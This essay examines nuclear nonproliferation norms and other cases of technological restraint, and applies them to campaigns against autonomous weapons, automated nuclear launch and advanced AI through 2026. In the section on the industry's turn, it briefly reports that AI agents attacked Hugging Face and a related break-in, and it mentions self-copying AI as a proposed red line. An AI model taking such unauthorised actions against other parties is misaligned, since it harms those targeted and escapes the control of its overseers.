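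The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states access to civilian nuclear technology, which can help them make a bomb, in return for a promise not to make one. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, counted 57 states that were running or building reactors, and cited an estimate that about 30 could build a bomb in a crash programme, so for those 30 restraint was a decision. India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, tested weapons in 1998. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Most of the other capable states have not built one.

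Sagan compares three models to explain such decisions. In the *security model*, a state builds the bomb when it faces a military threat, usually a nuclear one, that it cannot counter any other way. A weaker state looks for an ally with nuclear weapons instead. In this model, each new arsenal threatens another state, so the American bomb led to the Soviet one, the Chinese bomb to the Indian one, and the Indian bomb to the Pakistani one.

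The *domestic politics model* explains a nuclear weapons programme by the people inside the country who gain from it, such as nuclear scientists, military officers and politicians who need votes. Sagan's main example is India. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, but India neither rushed to build its own nor consistently sought an ally's protection. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb partly because of the cost, while the head of the Atomic Energy Commission lobbied for one. The next head of the commission halted preparations for a test. Indira Gandhi finally approved a test in 1974, on the advice of a few scientists and aides, and her defence minister heard about the decision ten days before the explosion. Her government was facing riots and a railway strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits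 that this does not prove her motive, but these events fit poorly with the idea that the test was a considered response to China.

In the *norms model*, leaders want or reject the bomb because of what it symbolises. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to national airlines, which poor countries set up because modern states are supposed to have them. France authorised secret weapons research in December 1954, before the 1956 Suez crisis, which writers often call decisive. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a similar Soviet threat but did not build a bomb. President Charles de Gaulle seems to have cared most about whether France would remain a great power.

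The three models lead to different views of what the treaty does. On the security model, it reassures each member that its neighbours are not building a bomb, and Article VI is a gesture to public opinion. On the domestic model, it creates officials whose careers depend on the treaty and who argue within their own governments against building a bomb. On the norms model, it changes what earns prestige. A nuclear test in 1960 brought a country into an exclusive club, but by the 1990s the countries that wanted to join were Iraq and North Korea. Article VI matters a great deal on this model, because the nuclear states cannot easily persuade others that the bomb is shameful while they treat it as essential.

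### States that gave up the bomb

A norm against possession explains little of South Africa's decision to destroy the six nuclear weapons it had built, which it did in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed them against Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and that the end of the Cold War had removed the threat. Sagan doubts this account. Preliminary research began in 1971, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which would be odd if the armed forces had asked for it. De Klerk requested a report on dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government burned the programme's records before revealing that the programme had existed. Sagan takes this as a strong sign that it feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely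 to win power.

Argentina and Brazil dropped their programmes in a joint declaration in 1990. Argentina had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain eight years earlier, so the security model would predict more interest in a bomb. According to Sagan, their new civilian governments wanted foreign trade and investment, and saw little value in expensive projects that the military and the atomic bureaucracy had run for their own benefit.

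Ukraine is the best evidence that norms can lead a state to give up nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than 4,000 nuclear weapons were on Ukrainian soil. Support for keeping them rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. But parliament voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons left Ukraine in June 1996.

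Ukraine declared in 1990 that it would have no nuclear weapons, mainly to assert its independence from Moscow, so politicians who later wanted an arsenal had to explain why the country should break that promise. The United States and its allies threatened economic penalties, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it easier for them to act together. The treaty also let Ukrainians see American money for dismantling the weapons as help in keeping the promise rather than as payment for an arsenal.

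The norm was not the only reason Ukraine gave up its warheads. Ukraine was under heavy economic pressure, and the United States offered assurances about its security. Moscow had also kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up less than the number of warheads suggests. Russia's 2022 invasion gave leaders elsewhere a reason to think that Ukraine had made a mistake.

### What the norm added

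Alliances, cost and pressure probably explain more of the restraint in building nuclear weapons than the norm does. Sagan accepts that the security model best explains most decisions to build, including the American, Soviet, Chinese, Israeli and Pakistani ones. Farago (2025) goes further in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several countries and concludes that norms and domestic politics matter, but that security concerns influence both. He warns the United States not to rely on norms alone to keep threatened allies from building a bomb.

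The norm seems to have made other pressures more effective. It gave states a common reason to penalise Ukraine, and gave Ukrainian politicians a respectable reason to give in. It also restrained the powerful states that had created it. In January 1995, despite Pentagon objections, the Clinton administration dropped its demand for the option to leave the nuclear test ban after ten years. It feared that non-nuclear states would see the demand as illegitimate and refuse to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

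Sagan thinks the nonproliferation norm could not have arisen without powerful states that believed it served their interests. He draws a parallel with the slave trade, which moral campaigners condemned but the British navy did much to suppress. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the strongest military powers to give up anything immediately, since they already had the bomb. A ban on superintelligence would first restrict the countries and companies closest to building it.

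A norm against using nuclear weapons can weaken a norm against building them. Some American allies have not built nuclear weapons because the United States threatens to use its own to defend them, and to use them first if necessary. If the norm against first use became so strong that nobody believed the threat, those allies would have more reason to build their own. But Sagan points out that the same threats show ambitious states that great powers rely on nuclear weapons. He expected the United States to face a painful choice between reassuring allies and strengthening the norm.

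### Maas on technologies left unbuilt

The bomb is one of many technologies that governments could have pursued further than they did. Maas collected such cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He was responding to the view that delaying advanced AI was hopeless, however dangerous it might be, because military and economic competition would always win. He called restraint a "key backup strategy" without claiming that it was desirable.

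Some of his cases are delays. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. Early research on neural networks, now the dominant kind of AI, may have lost decades because computers and funding suited a rival approach.

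In other cases governments abandoned a technology or never started developing it. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Treaties ended American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network. States have undertaken 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, counting some they only considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three-quarters of those programmes have left no arsenal.

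Maas believes that lists of weapons that states chose not to build are too short. Historians can count only documented cases, and a weapon that nobody built usually gets little attention, while dangerous new weapons and failed treaties are famous. When a government drops a promising project because of its risks, people also assume in hindsight that it could never have worked, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

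He grants that the motives are often hard to separate. Some governments thought the technology would fail or cost too much, and others fell into political infighting. He sees real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. But he finds the other motives useful too, because they suggest more ways to influence a decision. For example, a lawyer could change which agencies have an interest in a technology, or help steer investment towards different computer hardware.

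Maas names three features that helped past restraint and that he thought AI lacked or had only weakly. The first is a long and uncertain development path with no profitable uses along the way. A government can't sell a half-built bomb, so it must keep paying until the end and can save money at any point by stopping. AI developers can sell each model and use the income to train the next one. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after his essay, and in April 2023 Korzekwa pointed to Microsoft's recent investment of 10 billion dollars in the company.

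When a single institution controls a technology, it can end work on it with one decision. Several companies in more than one country now build the most capable AI models, and one that stops can expect the others to carry on.

The third feature, *public aversion*, has changed the most since 2022. American polls show widespread unease, and opposition has become better organised. Ruth and Meyers (2026) introduced the AI Resist List, a public database of resistance to the AI industry, in *Tech Futures* in May. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes entries including lawsuits, worker organising and community campaigns. The project's premise, that companies call AI inevitable to end the debate, is close to Maas's. But people who sue a company or organise a workplace may only want better treatment, and would not necessarily support a norm against building advanced AI.

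### Grace on races that nobody should want to win

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a broader case for restraint. She complains that people who feared human extinction from AI had spent years on ambitious plans to make it safe but dismissed slowing it down as unrealistic. She argues that societies often slow valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Without any agreement between them, many countries have held back from cloning people or altering their genes. A Chinese scientist went to prison after editing the genes of human embryos that became babies.

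She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace answers the fear of losing an arms race with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In this ordinary arms race, building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance *d* that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. If the rival does not build, building is worth 9 − 20*d* on average and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only if *d* is below 45 per cent. If the rival does build, building is worth −1 − 10*d* on average and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if *d* is below 90 per cent.

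Between 45 and 90 per cent, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. A norm could be decisive in this range, because both will hold back if each expects the other to. Below 45 per cent, they will race unless something else changes the payoffs.

Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how bad the players consider destruction. The game treats it as no worse than losing the race. If the players regard it as ten times worse, the first threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, a range that includes the new threshold. The 90 per cent threshold does not move, because once a rival builds, the danger exists whatever the player does. Greater fear of extinction can therefore stop a race from starting, but it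 gives players no more reason to drop out once a rival is building.

This last result depends on the assumptions that a second builder adds no danger and that neither player can make AI safer. Grace also tried a model in which safety work partly protects everyone, including the rival. In one example with a 7 per cent chance of doom and an opponent who ignored safety, a player still did best by putting all its effort into safety rather than speed.

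### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines its cases as those where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes a government that cancels a weapon because it costs too much. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more kinds of candidates that the group has not investigated, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

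The first case is geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century, for a cost of perhaps 1 to 10 billion. Climate scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe. But that is partly because the experiments were blocked. Most researchers avoided the subject for years, until the atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

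Nuclear power shows how restraint on use can slow development. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper to build as companies built more of them. Then public opposition and stricter rules reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose. Safety regulation made American plants about ten times more expensive to build. Italy banned nuclear power entirely, while France went on building. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors, rather than better ones. Korzekwa takes this as a sign that campaigners cannot easily steer a stigma once it exists.

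The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but no company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa attributes some of this caution to how people assign blame. An ethics board will face criticism if somebody dies in a trial it approved, but usually not if it delays a vaccine.

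He concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when a regulator enforces them, and that scientists have most influence in a field's early years. He is less sure about AI. Geoengineering was a small field when its researchers kept quiet about it, whereas many people have already built careers on AI. A nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Restraint on use slowed nuclear power, but it might not slow AI if developers can learn what they need from their own tests.

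### What a fair comparison would include

The main objection to these lists is that many of the cases were poor bets. No target would need a 10-gigaton bomb, so it is not surprising that nobody wanted one. Maas's list also includes Project Excalibur, an American plan for a space-based missile defence, but AI Impacts lists it separately from the resisted temptations. Even the three investigated cases are uncertain. Most of the benefit of cooling the planet or ending a pandemic sooner would have gone to the general public, and Korzekwa calls this his biggest reason for doubting that anyone resisted a strong temptation. He expects companies to be able to keep more of the value that AI creates.

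Geoengineering offers a partial reply. A technology can look unpromising because people restrained it before anyone could show that it worked. But the same argument could be used to defend almost any weak example of restraint, so the evidence has to come from what people believed at the time.

A fair set of cases would therefore include technologies that informed people at the time expected to bring large gains to whoever built them. It would also include failed attempts at restraint, since successes alone cannot show how often restraint works. The hydrogen bomb belongs in this set. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build it, some of them on moral grounds. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first. The table compares a few cases on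 the features that seem to matter most for AI.

| Technology | Gain to whoever builds it | Income along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, from 1949 | Large, in military power | None | The United States and the Soviet Union built it within a few years |
| Nuclear weapons in states such as Sweden | Uncertain, with possible costs to alliances and trade | Little | Most capable states have not built them |
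| Cooling the Earth with particles | Small, because the benefit is spread widely | None | No large-scale use |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes, from selling electricity | Growth slowed, and a few countries stopped |
| Gene-edited babies | Uncertain | Little so far | Very few known births |
| Advanced AI | Large, if it works | Yes, from each model | Development continues, with some pauses in 2026 |

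Of the technologies in the table, only advanced AI offers its builder both a large gain and income along the way. Nuclear power comes closest. Restraint there raised costs and reduced growth in some countries while others kept building. Grace would consider such a delay worthwhile because it gives people more time to make AI safe. It would be much less reassuring to someone who thinks the first superintelligence anywhere could be a disaster, since one country that kept building would be enough to create it.

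## How norms against particular AI uses have fared

Between 2015 and early 2023, writers including Asaro and Goldstein et al. suggested that norms against particular uses of AI could form. Three candidate norms now have a long enough record to assess. One forbids autonomous weapons, another requires a human to decide on any nuclear launch, and the newest would limit the building of advanced AI.

Counting supporters is the easiest way to measure a norm, but it is more informative to ask whether a government or company has given up something it wanted, and whether anyone who broke the norm faced consequences. The number of supporters can mislead. In October 2026, for example, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution that seeks the abolition of nuclear weapons. 150 countries voted for it, and the assembly has approved such a resolution every year for 33 years (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel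 Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), yet nine states still have nuclear weapons.

### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took its case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. One of these protocols bans blinding lasers, so campaigners had reason to think the CCW could ban a weapon early. The treaty's members put autonomous weapons on their agenda at the end of 2013, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal.

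Governments used that power repeatedly. By 2018 the members had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, and the United States and Russia blocked formal talks on a ban, according to Politico's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018). Frank Sauer said at the time that the rift between the two camps was growing. In December 2021 the treaty's Sixth Review Conference also failed to start negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. Amnesty International UK blamed Russian and American opposition in particular. Ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for new international law, and some campaigners began to think they would need a separate process.

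#### The wrong model for a campaign

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) that the campaign against autonomous weapons was held back partly by its own strategy. It had copied the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and they thought autonomous weapons were too different for this to work.

Autonomous weapons are harder to campaign against than landmines. Campaigners can hold up a landmine, and its victims can describe what it did to them, whereas autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon, and in 2021 hardly anyone could point to a victim. Earlier campaigns also argued that the weapons they opposed could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. That argument is risky for autonomous weapons because engineers may fix this technical weakness.

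Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners demand a duty to keep humans in control of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also wanted campaigners to make more use of the human dignity argument, that it is wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill even if it chooses accurately.

Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now urges states to combine prohibitions with regulations and to define "meaningful human control", though others were making similar arguments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These demands fit the technology better than a total ban would, but they are harder to express as a slogan.

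#### Votes at the United Nations

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly then passed its first resolution on the subject. Opponents could not block it because the assembly decides by vote, not by consensus as the CCW does.

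The resolution has come back every year, and the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on it first. There, 164 states voted for it in 2023. In 2024, 161 voted for it, 3 voted against and 13 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The number in favor was 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support has been broad but has not grown, because nearly all the states willing to vote for such a text did so the first time.

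Support shrinks as the demand becomes more specific. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says that 50 states, led by Ireland, called on 22 October 2026 for a strict mandate to negotiate. They wanted a group of experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Some of the drop from 163 states to 50 is because the CCW has only 128 parties, while the UN has 193 members. Most of it is probably because states find it easier to vote for a non-binding resolution than to back a negotiating mandate.

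#### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia first objected to the presence of outside observers and then demanded many changes to the final document, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). The United States had suggested in October that the negotiations could take five years, while campaigners wanted them to take one.

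The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of governmental experts will have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but said that Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

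The new mandate is slightly stronger than the last one. In November 2023 the members agreed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and they are now supposed to write the instrument itself. But neither mandate commits anyone to a treaty, and the same states can still block the result in 2028.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Exame quotes an unnamed diplomat who said, shortly before the end, that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* also describes Russia as the leading opponent. But it says the United States did not want binding limits either, and that Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey wanted only a political document. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the 50 states that had asked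 for a strict mandate a month earlier. Both reports rely on the Guardian, and both may be right, since a government can sign an ambitious appeal and then settle for much less.

#### Battlefield practice

Armies have begun using autonomous and AI-assisted weapons without waiting for diplomats to agree on limits. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones the year before, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anybody in that mode. Fortune (2021) mentioned reports of similar munitions in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia and of autonomous guns that Israel had deployed in its conflict with Hamas. Both sides in Ukraine have since used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and some attacks, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*.

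It is unclear how many of the weapons described as autonomous choose their own targets. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and several other wars, but counts drones in general, many of which have a human pilot. CNA reports that activists themselves think drones have struck independently only in select cases, with no widespread rollout.

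Stigma might explain this limited use, but so might unreliable software. A government that held back because of the norm would probably say so or complain about it, as Dulles did about the nuclear taboo. Instead, the Trump administration promised in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. No government has faced sanctions specifically for letting a machine choose a target, whereas the British prime minister crossed the Atlantic within days when Truman hinted at using the atomic bomb in Korea.

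Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has compared governments' position to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports his remark and the refusal of the United States and China to sign an international text on military AI. If he is right, a norm has to penalize betrayal as well as reassure each side that the other will hold back. In Grace's game, that reassurance can be enough when building is dangerous for everyone, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only makes betrayal more rewarding.

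#### What companies gave up

Companies have made the clearest sacrifices. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse and pledged not to design AI for weapons. No law required Google to withdraw, so the employees showed that Baum's intrinsic measures can work on a company. However, Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025.

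In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain, so the penalty fell on the company that kept to the norm. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was partly practical, since it said current models were not reliable enough for them.

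#### A treaty outside the consensus forum

The repeated failures in Geneva strengthen the case for the separate treaty that researchers at Uppsala University proposed. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, based the proposal on 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

1. An independent body can check what states do, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.
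2. States report on themselves, but nobody verifies the reports.
3. States can raise concerns with one another, but no binding procedure follows.
4. The agreement has no oversight at all.

Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements belong to the last group. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The researchers fear the same outcome for military AI as for the Biological Weapons Convention, for which states failed to agree on a verification system in 2001.

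These figures come from a two-day research event and describe what states wrote into their agreements, not whether they complied. A treaty can hold without inspectors, as the blinding-laser ban largely has, and the nuclear taboo never had them either. The count does show that an agreement without verification would not be unusual. Such an agreement would depend on reputation, and the Uppsala group thinks a treaty can put the reputations of even non-member states at risk.

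The researchers' model is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which began in 2007 after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had failed to produce an agreement on them. The United States, Russia and China never signed the resulting treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have openly used cluster munitions since. The researchers still regard the treaty as a gain.

A treaty of this kind can also lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the 1997 landmine ban, which Russia had never joined. Swissinfo counts such withdrawals among several recent setbacks for disarmament treaties. States that feel threatened by Russia would face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons, probably sooner, because drones already matter more in Ukraine than landmines did in most wars. The new two-year mandate also gives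 hesitant governments a reason to put off a separate treaty until 2028.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch began with the governments it restrains. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to some of the analysis that leads up to it.

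China took longer to agree. In September 2024 about 60 states, but not China, endorsed a document in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI that contained nearly the same language. Two months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only the decision, so it is narrower than the commitment the three Western powers made in 2022. In December 2024 the United States wrote into its annual defence law the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision should require positive human action.

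#### Cheap agreement or a real norm

The sceptical reading is that these governments promised not to do something none of them wanted to do. Even the Soviet Union kept people involved in Perimeter, a system it built in the 1980s that was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

There is some evidence that the norm against automating nuclear launch has influenced how people argue. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an automated nuclear response system, because new missiles left a president so little time to respond. Other specialists criticised the idea heavily. A month later General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI,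 singled out nuclear command as an area where he would hesitate. The burden of justification now falls mostly on people who want to automate a launch, which is the kind of shift Tannenwald looked for.

A better test is whether the governments would accept limits on AI they do want, such as systems that assess warnings of an attack or recommend a response. In 2025 more than 110 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, though all but Russia had made the 2022 commitment.

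Their votes suggest that these nuclear-armed states agree only to a rule they wrote themselves. The votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles, since nuclear-armed states generally resist resolutions in which other countries tell them how to run their arsenals. CIGI reports that a global commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI programs from ever being able to authorise nuclear strikes. That recommendation stays within what the nuclear powers have already accepted.

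Nobody is known to have broken the rule, so there is no evidence about the consequences of a violation. The agreement seems to demand little at present, but such commitments can become harder to abandon over time, as Ukraine's 1990 declaration against nuclear weapons did. A future American or Chinese leader who wanted to automate retaliation would similarly have to explain why the promises of 2022 and 2024 no longer applied.

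### Advanced AI

Efforts to build a norm around advanced AI are much more recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but no major laboratory announced a pause in response. The appeals of 2025 sought more lasting limits.

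#### The two appeals of 2025

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a few senior employees of AI companies. They asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

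The signatories gave examples of possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. This made the appeal easy to sign, which partly explains its large and varied list of supporters. By early October 2026, governments had not produced the kind of agreement the signatories asked for.

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a more definite demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

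The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, but that statement did not ask them to stop anything. As in the votes on autonomous weapons, those with the most to lose withheld their support once the demand became specific.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, also published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 per cent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The question combined a temporary ban with a permanent one. The CBS News survey of September 2026, in which very few people wanted to stop AI altogether, asked a broader question. Many Americans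 may therefore favour a condition that no developer can meet today and yet not think of themselves as supporters of a ban.

#### The industry's turn in 2026

In 2026 the debate shifted from prohibition to the pace of development. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

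Norm entrepreneurs usually come from outside the group they want to change, or from its edges. Here the head of a leading company asked for limits on his own industry, which gives the appeal unusual weight but also invites suspicion, because a company near the front may benefit if everyone slows down together. Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so that it would no longer have to stop when competitors were close behind.

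On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The Associated Press described the arrangement as self-policing. Trump called it "morally binding", and no court can enforce it.

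The September accord covers nearly all the leading American developers, which no earlier appeal had achieved, but it does not forbid any system or use. A company could build a superintelligence and still comply, as long as its auditors and directors followed the procedure. The accord therefore does not meet the demand of October 2025. It also falls short of Amodei's essay, since it contains nothing about slowing down together.

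OpenAI paused training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. These decisions cost money, but they followed from the company's own tests and incidents. There is no sign that competitors would have shunned OpenAI if it had gone ahead.

Nobody has faced consequences for breaking a norm against building advanced AI, since the companies have not agreed on one. A US senator did open an inquiry into OpenAI, but it concerned a break-in at another company, which would have been wrong even if people had done it with ordinary software.

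### From advocacy to habit

Goldstein and co-authors borrowed their three stages from a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that advocacy rarely turns into a cascade before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. They also thought the supporters must include *critical states*, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Britain and France, which had produced landmines, supported the ban on them in 1997, and this helped it spread even though the United States stayed out.

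The campaign against autonomous weapons passed the first threshold long ago. In October 2026, 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's members, voted for the resolution. The campaign has not passed the second threshold, because the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the most active developers, oppose binding rules. The norm has therefore stalled just short of a cascade. It is widely accepted, but mostly by states that do not have the weapons. The "autonomous weapons taboo" that Loke wrote about in 2018 has not formed. If drones that choose their own targets become as common as piloted ones before 2028, the campaign will have to end an established practice.

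Human control of nuclear launch followed the path in a different order, with practice coming before public commitment. No state is known to have delegated the launch decision to a computer, but governments put this restraint into words only in 2022. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to it. All four are critical states, as is Russia, which has not joined them. The norm resembles Paul's tradition of non-use more than Tannenwald's taboo, since the practice is stronger than any public feeling behind it. The practice also covers only the final decision, and using AI to advise the person who makes it is still too new to have become a habit.

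The norm against building advanced AI is still at the advocacy stage. It has well-known advocates and favourable polls, and since September 2026 the heads of several companies have said they want to slow down. It lacks an agreed standard that a company could visibly break. The accord could supply the first such standard if an auditor reported that a signatory had ignored its own controls and the other five companies and the White House then treated that company differently.
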